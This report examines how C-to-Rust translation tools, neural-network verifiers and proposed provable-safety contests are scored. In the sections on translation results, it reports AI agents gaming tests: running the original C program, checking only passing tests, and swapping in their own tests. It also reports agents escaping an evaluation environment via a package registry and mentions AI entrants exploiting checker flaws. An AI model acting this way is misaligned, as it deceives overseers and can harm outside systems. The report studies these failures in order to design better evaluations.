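| Interface, names and documentation | Nobody could use the code without reading all of it | The documentation is enough |

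Okhravi and colleagues recommend that reviewers first study the C code and agree how a skilled Rust programmer would translate it. Each reviewer then marks the translation independently and records their reasons, before the group discusses any large disagreements. This should make the marks more consistent, but Hall (2026) calls this quality "notoriously subjective" in *Ghosts in the Silicon*, an account of Wallach's keynote.

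Only one fixed rule connects the automatic results to the human marks. If Clippy reports a mistake or suspicious code, the mark for error handling and unsafe code can't be higher than 2 until someone resolves the problem. If another tool finds signs of undefined behaviour, the mark can't be higher than 1. Okhravi and colleagues give no weights for the six areas and no formula for a total.

So people who agree on every mark could still rank the translations differently. Suppose one translation gets five marks of 5 and one of 1, while another gets 4 in every area. The first has the higher average, 4.3 against 4, but a buyer who wanted no serious weaknesses would choose the second. Wallach's keynote included a chart of the teams' "idiomatic code quality", so DARPA has already summarised these results in some way.

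The automatic measures are also easy to manipulate. A programmer can tell Clippy to ignore a rule, in one place or throughout a project. This is sometimes justified. In one translation, Clippy flagged a number close to pi and suggested Rust's own constant, but the program needed the exact value used in the C code, as a comment in the translation explained. Okhravi and colleagues have also seen translations that turned off relevant rules for the whole project. Their software can't distinguish justified exceptions from unjustified ones, but the human reviewers take the difference into account.

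A translation may turn off warnings for practical reasons, not only as a deliberate trick. C2Rust's version of the greeting program begins by turning off seven kinds of compiler message, because mechanically converted code would otherwise trigger many of them.

Average complexity would be just as easy to improve. If a program has one function with a complexity of 9, adding nine trivial functions reduces the average to 1.8 without making the difficult function any easier to read. Okhravi and colleagues do not report that any team has done this.

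### What Clippy misses in translated code

Clippy's rules mainly describe mistakes people make when writing normal Rust. To see how well the rules work on translated code, Tadesse and colleagues compared four Rust versions of seven standard Unix commands. Three came from C2Rust, C2SaferRust and TranslationGym, a system in which a language model translates the C code directly. Human programmers wrote the fourth.

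Clippy gave no warnings classed as problems with thread safety, error handling, compatibility or sudden program stops in any version. GPT-4o, a language model that the researchers used as a second checker, reported many in all four. Some of its warnings may have been false alarms, so the totals don't show how many faults the code contained, but the individual examples are convincing. This one is slightly simplified:

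```rust
static mut file_name: *const c_char = std::ptr::null();

pub unsafe extern "C" fn close_stdout_set_file_name(file: *const c_char) {
    file_name = file;
}
```

The function stores an address in a global variable. If the caller later releases the memory at that address, the variable points to memory the program no longer owns. Clippy did not warn about this. In another case, a function gave access to a shared global variable, and Clippy warned only that the function's documentation lacked a section on safety.

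One reason is that many Clippy rules look for misuse of Rust's own types, such as its standard list type. Code that imitates C and avoids those types doesn't trigger these rules, so less idiomatic code can produce fewer warnings of some kinds. The laboratory's count of unsafe operations partly compensates, because it includes raw pointers and changeable global variables, but it does not cover commands that abruptly stop the program. Clippy has optional rules against commands that do this when a value is missing, but they are not in the five groups that the laboratory uses, so human reviewers have to look for such commands.

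Clippy can also rate the worse of two translations higher. Human programmers had written a detailed comment explaining a fast way to copy data, and Clippy flagged it because the first paragraph was too long. TranslationGym's much shorter comment on its own code passed.

Even the way researchers count warnings can favour poor code. Tadesse and colleagues report warnings per 1,000 lines because the versions differ greatly in length. C2Rust's version of `pwd`, a command that prints the name of the current folder, has 5,859 lines, while the human version has 163. At 10 warnings per 1,000 lines, the long version would have about 59 warnings, but the short one would exceed that rate with just two.

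### Speed and memory

The laboratory measures a tool's speed in thousands of lines of C translated per hour. It times the whole job on Amazon's cloud, including setting up the computer and moving files. These extra steps lower the measured speed most for small programs. If a tool translates 300 lines in one minute but the other steps take two minutes, its measured speed falls from 18,000 lines an hour to 6,000. The measure does not include the cost of using AI models.

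The laboratory also compares the running time and memory use of the C and Rust programs. To make the timings fairer, a script runs the tests in random order and starts with practice runs that don't count. Very short programs sometimes finish before the memory tool can record anything, but Okhravi and colleagues say this is rare.

### When the measures disagree

Okhravi and colleagues list the four measures in rough order of importance: correctness, safety, performance and idiomaticity. This order does not determine how much of one measure a translator should give up for another. A library needs some unsafe operations to remain compatible with C. If the greeting program is given no name, stopping with an error would be safer than inventing one, but reviewers may mark down code that stops so abruptly.

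Tadesse and colleagues found a similar conflict in a function that resizes a block of memory. C2SaferRust's version returns a null pointer when the requested size is zero and there is no existing block, as C code might expect. TranslationGym's version stops the whole program whenever the requested size is zero. It looks more like ordinary Rust, but a program that relied on the old behaviour would fail.

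DARPA can tolerate such conflicts because it is paying for research and does not have to name a winner. After the first tests, on small programs written for the purpose, Wallach thought it was too early to say that any team was winning or losing. The organisers of a prize contest would have to decide in advance how many unsafe operations count as much as one failed test.

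## How good are the translators, and what do passing tests leave unproved?

The best translators now pass TRACTOR's tests on most small programs, but larger programs are harder to judge. In one experiment, six translations passed every test the translator had seen, then failed between 8% and 38% of new tests. Stronger methods could rule out such failures, but most have worked only on programs of up to about a thousand lines.

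### Rules, language models and hybrids

C2Rust translates by fixed rules that keep the C program's unchecked pointers, so the result usually behaves like the original but is hardly any safer. *Mostly Automatic Translation of Language Interpreters from C to Safe Rust* (Wang, Paulsen and colleagues, 2026) tested C2Rust on six interpreters, which are programs that run code written in another language, such as JavaScript. Four of the translations passed every test, and a fifth passed 184 of 187. The sixth failed all its tests because C2Rust mishandled data structures of variable length. For the awk interpreter, C2Rust turned 6,332 lines of C into 28,215 lines of Rust with 2,327 raw pointers.

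C2Rust did much worse when Farrukh and colleagues ran it on 24 other programs. It converted 21, but only 15 of the translations compiled and only five passed their tests. One reason may be that Wang and colleagues adjusted the build process and fixed errors in C2Rust's output before testing it.

A language model can reorganise code as a programmer would, but it makes mistakes that a rule-based translator avoids. For example, C's `fputs` function stops printing at the first zero byte. Farrukh and colleagues' translator, ORBIT, replaced it with Rust's `write_all`, which prints everything. The two functions usually give the same output, and the translation passed 75% of its test vectors.

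Hybrid tools combine language models with conventional program analysis. *CRISP & CLEAR* describes one that Galois is building for TRACTOR with two universities and Immunant, a developer of C2Rust. CRISP rewrites a program in small steps and uses program analysis to guide the model and reject bad changes. Galois gives no test results for it.

SACTOR, another hybrid, first produces Rust that keeps the C program's interfaces and may contain unsafe code, then tries to make that Rust safe and idiomatic. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *SACTOR* that the tool completed the first step for 32 of 50 C projects, but the second for only eight.

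### How Intel's IDEAS works

Intel's IDEAS uses a language model only to write code. Ordinary software chooses what to translate next and decides whether to accept the result. Arvinte and Cornelius describe these steps:

1. IDEAS divides the program into functions, data structures and global variables. It puts them in order, so that each comes after the ones it depends on, and groups any that depend on each other.
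2. For each item, it collects the related Rust code written so far and examples of how the C program uses the item.
3. The model translates the item. If the compiler finds an error or any unsafe code, IDEAS tries again, up to a set limit.
4. The model writes a wrapper that lets the remaining C code call the new Rust code. IDEAS rejects the wrapper if the model has changed the form that C programs expect.
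5. IDEAS replaces the C item with the Rust version and runs the available tests on the mixed program. If a test fails, it translates the item again from scratch.
6. When the whole program is in Rust, IDEAS removes the wrappers and the unsafe code in them.

The examples in step 2 matter because a C declaration may not show what kind of data a pointer leads to. One data structure that Intel translated contains this line:

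```c
void *hash_table;
```

A `void *` pointer in C can point to data of any type. For one such pointer in a structure, the type is clear only from a function elsewhere in the program. When IDEAS included that function, GPT-5.6 Sol chose the right Rust type in all ten attempts. A wrong choice could have forced developers to rewrite every function that used the structure.

IDEAS tries to catch such errors early by converting sample data from the C form to the Rust form and back, then checking that nothing has changed. But the same model writes the data structure, the conversion code and the test in one response. Arvinte and Cornelius acknowledge that the model could write a test that always passes.

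### Results so far

CRUST-Bench, a benchmark outside TRACTOR, contains 100 C projects that average 958 lines. Khatry, Zhang and colleagues (2025) wrote a safe Rust interface and tests for each one. The table shows how many programs passed all their tests.

| Programs | Tool or model | Date | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRACTOR Battery 01, 150 programs | Six TRACTOR teams | By April 2026 | 82.2% on average |
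| 13 of the hardest in Battery 01 | ORBIT | April 2026 | 9 |
| TRACTOR Battery 02, 80 programs | IDEAS with GPT-5.4 and test feedback | August 2026 | 70 |
| TRACTOR Battery 02, 80 programs | IDEAS with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and test feedback | August 2026 | 75 |
| CRUST-Bench, 100 projects | OpenAI o1, one attempt | 2025 | 15 |
| CRUST-Bench, 100 projects | Claude Opus 4, one attempt | August 2025 | 22 |
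| CRUST-Bench, 100 projects | OpenAI o3, three rounds of repairs | August 2025 | 48 |
| 24 CRUST-Bench projects, mostly large | ORBIT with Qwen3-Coder-480B | April 2026 | 22 |

The first row comes from Lincoln Laboratory's evaluation, as Farrukh and colleagues summarise it. The best team translated 98.7% of the programs and the worst translated 48.0%, a difference of about 76 programs.

ORBIT succeeded on nine of the 13 hardest programs, compared with an average of 6.3 for the teams. These programs were chosen for the teams' failures, so a new tool of equal quality would probably do better on them than the teams did, because it would not fail on exactly the same ones.

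Without test feedback, IDEAS completed 63 programs with GPT-5.4 and 73 with Claude Sonnet 4.6. These lower figures better indicate how IDEAS would do on hidden tests.

How a tool organises the work can matter as much as which model it uses. Khatry and colleagues' own repair method solved only six of ORBIT's 24 projects with the same Qwen model. Stronger models have appeared since these experiments were run, so repeating the experiments today would probably give higher scores.

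### A translation that compiled and crashed

The compiler missed faults in the libgit2 program from the introduction, which compiled without unsafe code but crashed in use. IDEAS used Claude Opus 4.6 to translate about 4,600 items at an average of 55 cents each, or roughly $2,500 in total. Arvinte and Cornelius left out the program's own tests to find out how much work it would take to repair a translation known only to be memory-safe.

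One of the commands that crashed was `git blame`, which shows who last changed each line of a file. It failed because of a confusion between two kinds of comparison:

```rust
std::ptr::eq(a, b)  // Are a and b the same object in memory?
a == b              // Do a and b have the same contents?
```

The translation compared addresses where it should have compared contents, so the result was always false. Both comparisons are memory-safe, and the compiler cannot determine which one the programmer needs. The model had also left several file operations as stubs, which are functions that can compile but do no work.

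The repair took eight hours of human work and $6.50 worth of Claude Sonnet 4.6. Afterwards, `git blame` gave exactly the right output on Git's own source code. This is encouraging if some manual repair is acceptable, but an exact match for one command on one project is weak evidence that the program's other commands work.

### Perfect scores, then new tests

Wang and colleagues gave their translator, Reboot, tests to work with. Reboot removes features from a C interpreter until little more than a "hello world" program remains. It translates that program, then restores the features one by one, testing the Rust version at every stage. AI agents based on Claude Sonnet 4.5 do the work, and other agents check it.

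Reboot translated all six interpreters into Rust without unsafe code. Each translation took 28 to 90 hours and cost $460 to $1,780. People had to intervene one to 11 times per program, usually for about five minutes.

One of the researchers also wrote new tests for each interpreter, with help from an AI agent, and kept them hidden from Reboot:

| Interpreter | Lines of C | Supplied tests passed | New tests passed |
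|---|---|---|---|
| wren | 8,325 | 851 of 851 | 134 of 146 (92%) |
| awk | 6,332 | 279 of 279 | 160 of 203 (79%) |
| gnu-bc | 7,525 | 134 of 134 | 99 of 126 (79%) |
| mujs | 17,090 | 187 of 187 | 163 of 218 (75%) |
| picoc | 8,486 | 154 of 154 | 139 of 200 (70%) |
| pocketpy | 23,271 | 83 of 83 | 125 of 203 (62%) |

The original C programs pass all the new tests, so every failure shows a difference between the two versions. The supplied tests ran between 74% and 88% of the lines in each C program, so they were not obviously poor. But a line that works for one input may fail for another. The interpreter with the most supplied tests did best on the new ones and the interpreter with the fewest did worst, although six programs are too few to establish a rule.

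A translation can pass every supplied test and still fail many others. The researchers made a second translation of mujs, a JavaScript interpreter, without removing and restoring features, and it also passed all 187 supplied tests. They then ran both translations on 9,853 tests from JavaScript's official test suite, all of which the C version passes. The first translation passed 84% and the second only 36%.

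AI agents can also pass tests without doing the work. When the researchers tried to translate pocketpy in one step, an agent ran the original C program instead of translating it. In a second attempt, the managing agent told the checking agents to look only at tests that already passed.

Farrukh and colleagues had a similar problem when they asked an agent to translate a whole program with a single prompt. The result compiled and passed its tests, but the agent had translated only 64% of the functions and replaced about 450 tests with 12 of its own. An evaluator can prevent this by using its own tests, as Lincoln Laboratory does, and by making sure the translation cannot access the C program.

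### Stronger evidence than tests

To see what the alternatives offer, take a C function that averages two whole numbers:

```c
unsigned average(unsigned a, unsigned b) {
  return (a + b) / 2;
}
```

A translator might produce this Rust version:

```rust
fn average(a: u32, b: u32) -> u32 {
    ((a as u64 + b as u64) / 2) as u32
}
```

Both versions return 7 as the average of 4 and 10. But the Rust version adds the numbers using 64 bits, while the C version normally uses 32 and starts again from 0 if the sum is too large. If both inputs are 2,147,483,648, the C version returns 0 and the Rust version returns the correct average. The two functions are therefore not equivalent, although the Rust version is arguably better.

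More tests may not reveal the difference. Arvinte and Cornelius had Claude Mythos Preview write tests for 68 small C libraries. The tests covered 88% of the branches (the alternative paths through the code) and cost an average of $13 per library. But `average` has only one path, so the test with 4 and 10 already covers it completely.

Fuzzing runs both versions on many generated inputs and compares the results. With random 32-bit numbers, it would expose the difference in `average` almost immediately, because about half of all pairs have a sum too large for 32 bits. Fuzzing can miss rarer differences. If two functions differ for only one 64-bit input, a fuzzer trying a million random inputs a second would take almost 600,000 years on average to find it. Fuzzing individual functions also requires software that converts C data into the Rust equivalent. Zhou and colleagues report that problems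 with this conversion caused nearly half the errors in one such system, Flourine.

A symbolic check uses an SMT solver to look for inputs on which the two programs give different results, much as a verifier looks for inputs that violate an assertion. For `average`, it would find a pair like the one above. Loops and complicated data make the formulas much larger, so these tools, like CBMC, often check only a limited number of loop iterations. Zhou and colleagues report that VERT, which combines fuzzing with symbolic checks, fails on programs with complex data structures.

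Galois wants to go further with CLEAR, which compares C and Rust programs after compilers turn both into LLVM code. CLEAR uses Vellvm, a mathematical definition of what LLVM code means, and covers programs with several threads. Galois says CLEAR "formally verifies" equivalence but also that it "cross-checks execution traces", the records of individual runs. Comparing traces covers only the recorded runs, not every possible run as a proof would, so it is unclear how strong CLEAR's guarantee will be.

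Another approach is to prove once that a translator's rules preserve a program's behaviour, instead of checking each translation separately. Scylla applies fixed rules of this kind to a subset of C and produces safe Rust. *&INATOR* (Chen, Coughlin and Bond, 2026) classifies its results as correct, but says that Scylla cannot generally handle programs in which several pointers refer to the same data. Some of these programs would be infeasible to rewrite in a form that Scylla accepts.

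Chen and colleagues' own tool, &INATOR, solves part of the problem for a wider range of programs. It uses an SMT solver to choose Rust types for a program's functions and data structures, so that a correct translation into safe Rust is possible. Someone still has to write the functions and show that they are correct.

The program sizes for Flourine, VERT and RustAssure, another symbolic tool, come from Khatry and colleagues and Farrukh and colleagues.

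| Method | What a positive result guarantees | Size of programs |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | The same results on the tested inputs | Up to 23,000 lines with Reboot |
| Fuzzing both versions | No difference on the inputs tried | 68 lines on average for Flourine |
| Symbolic check | No difference on any input within the tool's limits | About 100 lines for VERT and 900 for RustAssure |
| &INATOR | The chosen types allow a correct safe translation | A few thousand lines, in several hours |
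| Scylla's rules | The same behaviour, for C code that the rules accept | Limited mainly by the features of C it supports |
| CLEAR | The same behaviour, if it works as planned | Galois gives no sizes |

Even a complete proof of equivalence would not show that the program is correct, because an equivalent translation keeps the original's mistakes. The proof would also have to exclude inputs that cause undefined behaviour, as the laboratory's automatic score does, so a team would still need a separate guarantee of memory safety.

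### Persuading a team to give up its C code

Wallach says TRACTOR must ultimately convince teams to abandon their old C code, which will take evidence that the Rust translation is equivalent. He considers this evidence harder to produce than the translation itself, partly because old programs often lack good tests.

Wallach cites an industry estimate of $1 trillion for rewriting a billion lines of code, or $1,000 a line. The AI models cost about two cents a line for libgit2 and six to 11 cents a line for Reboot's interpreters. These AI prices exclude most of the human work, especially showing that the new program can replace the old one. If translation becomes this cheap, showing that will probably account for most of the remaining cost.

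To test how much security translation adds, Wang and colleagues put 20 old security flaws back into the C version of mujs and translated it with Reboot. In the Rust version, 14 of the flaws were gone. Four others no longer corrupted memory but could still cause failures, such as a crash. The remaining two let an attacker crash the program by making it nest function calls until it ran out of stack space, which safe Rust does not prevent. The translations in the main experiment took between 1.16 and 2.62 times as long as the C programs to run the supplied tests.

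Some code cannot move entirely to safe Rust. Arvinte and Cornelius point out that firmware has to use assembly code or control hardware directly, which requires unsafe Rust.

Wallach lists other dangers that would remain even if all C and C++ code became safe Rust. Attacks such as Spectre and Meltdown exploit the processor's timing, not mistakes in memory use. A memory-safe program can also misread its input, for example by treating text from a user as a database command. Rust programs can still stop unexpectedly. In November 2025, code that assumed a missing value was present led to an outage at Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company.

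## Could a government run a provable-safety challenge with trustworthy scoring?

A government could probably run a challenge with trustworthy scoring for small C libraries. A compiler and proof checkers could confirm most of what entrants claim about a Rust translation, and people would have to agree only on fairly short specifications. A contest for AI systems would be much harder, because today's tools prove only narrow properties of neural networks and nobody has defined harm precisely enough for a checker.

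### Three possible tasks

| Task | What a machine could certify | What people would have to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Prove that existing C code has no memory errors | No permitted input makes the program read or write memory it should not | Which inputs to permit, and how the hardware behaves |
| Translate C into Rust and prove equivalence | The Rust code is memory-safe and gives the same results as the C code on every permitted input | Which of the C program's quirks to keep |
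| Prove a property of an AI system | Every input in a given range leads to a permitted output | Whether the range and the permitted outputs capture what matters |

The first task needs the least specification, because memory safety means the same thing for every program. But the organisers must still decide which inputs a proof has to cover. This function returns one element of an array:

```c
int get(const int *a, int n, int i) {
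  if (i >= n) return 0;
  return a[i];
}
```

The function rejects values of `i` that are too high but not negative ones, so an input of −1 makes it read memory before the start of the array. An entrant who could choose the assumptions might assume that `i` is never negative and submit a valid proof that the function is safe. The organisers would also need a certificate format, since SV-COMP awards points for "True" on memory safety without requiring any evidence.

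C code can be proved memory-safe only if it is already free of memory errors, whereas translating it to Rust can remove them. The Rust compiler then checks memory safety, so the entrant's proof need only cover the program's behaviour. Most methods for proving equivalence have handled at most about a thousand lines of code, so a fair contest would have to start with small libraries.

### What tools can prove about neural networks

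The third task already has a contest, VNN-COMP, which has tested verifiers for neural networks every year since 2020. A network computes its output through many simple steps, and a verifier can follow a whole range of inputs through them. Suppose that a and b both lie between 0.4 and 0.6 in this tiny network:

h = max(0, a − b)

y = 1 − 2h

The difference a − b lies between −0.2 and 0.2, so h lies between 0 and 0.2 and y between 0.6 and 1. This proves that y is above 0.5 for every one of the infinitely many permitted inputs. In larger networks, the calculated ranges often become too wide to show whether the property holds, so verifiers split the problem into smaller cases, but there may be far too many to check.

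*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the competition's tasks. Many concern robustness, meaning that small changes to an image don't change how the network classifies it. Others concern networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision, or that predict settings for a power grid.

The networks range from about 100 parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, to 138 million. The largest is an image classifier with only 18 tasks, some of which change a single pixel. One set of tasks uses image classifiers built on the transformer, the basic design of language models, but these have at most 76,000 parameters, while large language models have billions. Even for small networks, the guarantees can be incomplete. One classifier classified 83.5% of its test images correctly, but the winning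 verifier could prove that it stayed correct under tiny pixel changes for only 66.0%.

A proof may also cover less than its subject suggests. In one task, a network recognises when a user is asking whether a chatbot is human. Another program first turns each sentence into 30 numbers, and the verifier checks the network on a box of values around several rewordings of the question. If a user uses a wording whose numbers fall outside the box, the proof doesn't apply.

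### Wrong results at VNN-COMP

A correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150, so answering raises the expected score only if the answer is more than 93.75% likely to be right, almost the same threshold as in SV-COMP. The organisers usually don't know the right answer. If two tools disagree, the one that reports a violation must supply an input that breaks the property. A false claim that the property holds therefore earns points unless some tool finds such an input.

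The tool SobolBox benefited from this. It samples a network's outputs and may report that a property holds if it finds no violation. Its developer calls these answers "high-confidence but unsound". The organisers credited SobolBox with 204 such answers and recorded only two wrong results.

Eight of the 13 tools at least once gave a wrong answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample. Agate did so 955 times, partly because a late bug spoiled its counterexamples, and NeuralSAT did so 94 times but still came fourth. Agate's penalties far exceeded its gains, but its final score was 0. The organisers evidently don't let scores fall below zero, so further errors don't affect a tool's score once it reaches zero.

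Two sets of tasks help expose such errors. One consists of networks built from 100 SAT formulas with known answers, and the other contains counterexamples that common search methods tend to miss. A government could plant similar tasks in its own contest. Ladner and colleagues' longer-term goal is to require proofs for claims that a property holds.

Two researchers used the AI coding tool Claude Code to create an entrant, Vibecheck, in two months. It came second and had no wrong results in the main track.

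### Can anyone specify harm?

David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed a much broader kind of guarantee in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). In their approach, a world model describes how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier shows that, according to the world model, the system meets the specification. For an AI system that controls a dam, the world model might cover rainfall and the flow through the gates, and the specification might require that water never rise above the wall.

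The world model doesn't have to describe everything. It can use cautious assumptions, such as more rain than has ever fallen. The guarantee can be an upper limit on the probability of harm instead of a certainty.

Critics object that the physical world and harm are too complicated to specify. A landslide could block the dam's gates, or a sensor could freeze. If the model left out these events, a proof based on it would still pass the checker. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2016) notes that conventional software runs on a known machine, whereas robots work in places "at best partially known by the system designer". *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists guaranteed safety among its research areas but acknowledges that sound models of the world "remain challenging to construct".

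Kang and Kim (2026) argue in *Safety Is Π1, Provability Is Σ1* that a proof of safety moves the risk to four places. The checker may accept an invalid proof, the logic may be inconsistent, the definitions may not capture what people mean by safety, or the model may not match the deployed system. An attacker can directly test whether the model matches the deployed system.

But Kang and Kim also give an example of why passing tests is not enough. In July 2026, AI agents escaped from an evaluation environment that OpenAI had tested and validated. They got out through a package registry, a service that supplies software, which had restricted internet access. Roughly 700 agents went on to attack the AI company Hugging Face.

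This suggests that an easier AI task for a contest would be to prove a property of the software that confines an AI system, rather than of the system itself. The organisers would still have to list every route out of confinement, because a proof that covered only the monitored routes would have missed the registry.

The two sides disagree less about narrow systems than about general ones. Engineers already build models of dams, and a monitor can switch to a backup controller when measurements stop fitting the model. The critics have the better case on general systems, because an assistant that answers any question has no comparable model, and its advice may help one person and harm another.

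### Valid proofs about the wrong game

An experiment with computer games shows that a proof can be correct while the model it relies on is wrong. In *Algebraic World Model* (Pan, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), an AI system explored games without being told the rules. It wrote its own version of the rules in Lean and proved that certain levels could not be won within a given number of moves.

All six proofs passed Lean's kernel, but two overstated the budget needed to win. On one level the true minimum was 19, but a valid proof gave it as 20 because the AI system had not discovered that a block can collect fuel by growing onto it.

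The researchers then planted errors in three of their models and proofs to see which ones their checks would catch:

| Planted error | Detected |
|---|---|
| Invalid certificate | 12 of 12 |
| Mismatch between the Python and Lean versions of a model | 3 of 3 |
| Reversed bound | 3 of 3 |
| Statement that is true only because nothing meets its conditions | 6 of 6, by a separate audit |
| Wrong rule in the model | 0 of 18 |
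| Wrong goal or version of the model | 0 of 6 |

Only comparison with the real game could reveal the wrong rules. After the AI system corrected its two bad models, the researchers checked all six proofs against the game's own program and found that five held there too. This check was possible because the program can generate every possible move within the budget, which nobody can do for the physical world.

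The experiment also suggests an easy precaution. Contest organisers could require entrants to publish, with every proof, a list of the rules it relies on. When Claude Opus 5.5 looked for a planted mistake on the easier level, it found a conflict with the game in 16 of 42 attempts without such a list and in 29 with it. The list helped much less on the harder level, where successes rose from one to three in 21 attempts.

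### What governments are funding

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has already moved from broad guarantees towards software. Through its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme, first led by Dalrymple, ARIA aimed to show that AI could work in safety-critical settings under mathematical guarantees. It also wanted to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind a "gatekeeper" that enforces those guarantees.

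ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* reports that by May 2026 the agency had moved £18 million from training AI models to building verification tools, cancelled a planned second round of projects on physical systems, and turned to cybersecurity. Nora Ammann, who now directs the programme, thinks timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

ARIA's cybersecurity call comes closest to a provable-safety challenge. *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* puts its budget at £20 million. According to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*, three to six teams will each receive £2.5 million to £3.5 million to build security-critical components with machine-checked proofs. They work in eight-week cycles, and a separate red team attacks every system in each cycle. The money comes as grants, so the call doesn't need a scoring rule that ranks the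 teams. But the red team is worth copying, because a successful attack on a correctly proved component reveals a missing property or a false assumption.

DARPA funds related work through contracts. DARPA's *PROVERS* describes a programme that aims to help ordinary software engineers design programs that are easy to prove correct, and to reduce the work of repairing proofs when code changes. Hardin (2025) presented one team's approach, which combines Rust components, the Verus verifier and the seL4 kernel.

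Another DARPA programme, expMath, was under way in 2026 and aims to develop an AI collaborator for mathematicians. HigherGov (2026), a site that tracks US government contracts, lists an award to the University of California, Los Angeles, worth up to $5.0 million and running until March 2029. Better tools for mathematical proof could help with software too, but expMath doesn't score software safety.

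The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, has proposed the "Great Refactor", which would use AI to rewrite widely used open-source C code in Rust. It is a plan for producing safer code, not a contest, and its success would depend on maintainers adopting the results. Some evidence suggests that such rewriting helps. Wallach notes that Google has spent several years moving sensitive parts of Android to Rust and now sees substantially fewer memory-safety flaws, though some remain.

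### One possible challenge

The following design is an illustration, and its deadlines and sums of money are invented. Entrants submit tools that translate small C parsers into Rust. A parser turns incoming data, such as a file or a network message, into a form the rest of the program can use. Wallach says hand-written parsers are arguably the source of 80% of catalogued flaws in C and C++ code. Parsers also suit a contest because many data formats have a published standard that a specification can be based on.

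Take a message whose first byte gives the length of the text that follows. A careless C parser trusts that number and may read beyond the end of the message, much as the Heartbleed bug of 2014 did. The specification could be:

- If the message contains at least as many further bytes as its first byte promises, return that many.
- Otherwise, including when the message is empty, return an error.

The first rule preserves what the C program does with valid messages. The second replaces undefined behaviour with a decision the organisers make before the contest.

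The contest then runs in five steps:

1. Six months before the deadline, the organisers publish 100 practice parsers, their specifications and the two proof checkers. They freeze another 300 parsers and specifications, keep them secret and publish a digital fingerprint of them. Anyone can later confirm that nobody changed a task.
2. Entrants submit their tools, and an evaluator runs them on the hidden parsers without internet access.
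3. For each parser, a tool may decline to answer or deliver Rust code with a proof that the code meets the specification. The compiler rejects any unsafe code outside a wrapper that the organisers supply.
4. Two checkers, written by separate teams, must both accept the proof.
5. For three months, a red team looks for inputs on which an accepted translation breaks its specification.

Entrants prove that their Rust code meets the specification, and the organisers use testing and review to check the specification against the C program. This avoids the need for a formal definition of C, but the proofs still need one for Rust. If both checkers use the same faulty definition of Rust, they can make the same mistake.

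An accepted translation earns 2 points, and a false claim loses 198, the penalty for a 99% confidence threshold under the formula from SV-COMP's scoring. Three teams might finish like this:

| Team | Correct translations | False claims | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 240 | 0 | 480 |
| B | 298 | 2 | 200 |
| C | 150 | 0 | 300 |

Team B comes last despite translating the most parsers correctly, which is the intended result if a buyer needs to rely on every claim.

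The number of hidden tasks matters as well. If 1% of a tool's claims were false, it would have a 37% chance of getting through 100 tasks without an error, but only a 5% chance of getting through 300.

The penalty works only if someone finds the false claims. Suppose that the red team finds one in ten and the rest keep their 2 points. A false claim then costs 18 points on average:

0.1 × 198 − 0.9 × 2 = 18

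Answering is now worthwhile when confidence exceeds 18/20, or 90%, instead of 99%. Some of the budget for a larger prize might therefore be better spent on the red team.

The organisers could also hide ten extra tasks with contradictory specifications, such as requiring two different results for the same message. No program can meet these specifications, so an accepted proof would reveal a flaw in the checkers.

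### Bounties and rescoring

Prize money gives an entrant a reason to keep a checker flaw secret. If the prize is £1 million and a flaw offers a 50% chance of winning without being caught, the secret is worth £500,000 to that entrant. A bounty doesn't have to match this, because an outsider with no chance of winning may report the same flaw for much less. Once the organisers repair the flaw, no entrant can exploit it.

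The organisers might offer a bounty of £100,000 for a false claim that both checkers accept and £25,000 for one that only one checker accepts. They should open the bounty when they publish the checkers and let entrants claim it without leaving the contest. A smaller bounty could cover faulty practice specifications, such as one that a useless program satisfies. Because someone may find a flaw after the contest, the organisers could hold back half of each prize for a year.

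They would keep every translation and proof. After repairing a checker, they would suspend the ranking, check all the proofs again and apply rules that they had announced in advance:

| What turns out to be wrong | Consequence |
|---|---|
| An accepted translation breaks its specification | The entrant's 2 points become −198 |
| A proof fails in the repaired checker, but nobody finds a bad input | The 2 points become 0 unless the entrant supplies a new proof for the same code within 30 days |
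| The specification misstates what the parser should do | The organisers remove the task for everyone |
| An entrant knowingly exploited a checker flaw | Disqualification |

The second rule protects honest entrants whose tools happened to rely on a bug. The fourth would be hard to enforce because an AI system may find an exploit without its developers noticing. The penalties therefore can't depend on proving intent.

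### Who would do the work?

Specialists in each data format, specialists in formal verification, and at least one maintainer of C parsers would write the specifications. Two people would draft each specification separately, then resolve any differences. The firmware study at Intel took 10 to 12 person-months for a similar number of tasks, and those covered only selected properties, so 400 full specifications would probably take longer.

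An evaluator that has no entry in the competition would run the machines, as MIT Lincoln Laboratory does for TRACTOR. A second institution would repeat a random tenth of the runs and recheck all the proofs. This would guard against mistakes by the evaluator and would cost little compared with the prizes.

A panel of three would hear appeals and publish its reasons. Its members should have no ties to the entrants and should not have written the specifications, since entrants would often appeal on the grounds that a specification was wrong. Entrants could appeal until the end of the red team's three months, and anyone could report a checker flaw after that.

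### Three objections

Developers improve what a contest scores, so easy properties may crowd out important ones. Memory safety, for example, is far easier to score than whether a program protects people's privacy. The organisers can reduce this effect by letting people who depend on the software choose the tasks. They can also award more points for difficult properties, as long as the penalty rises in proportion. A reward of 4 points needs a penalty of 396 to keep the 99% threshold. Some important properties will still be missing, but memory-safety flaws are common enough to justify a contest that does little more than remove them.

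AI entrants will also search for flaws in the checkers, and the false Collatz proof passed two checkers with unrelated bugs. A second checker and a bounty make such an attack less likely to succeed but don't rule it out. Storing the proof is better protection because people can look for the flaw as long as the proof exists, using the same AI models as the cheat.

Finally, a safety label may suggest more safety than anyone has proved. Keynote speaker Anjana Rajan warns in an abstract for the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Summit 2026 Abstracts* (2026) that each component may behave exactly as proven while the whole system remains unpredictable. For example, a secure parser can pass a harmful command to a program that executes it.

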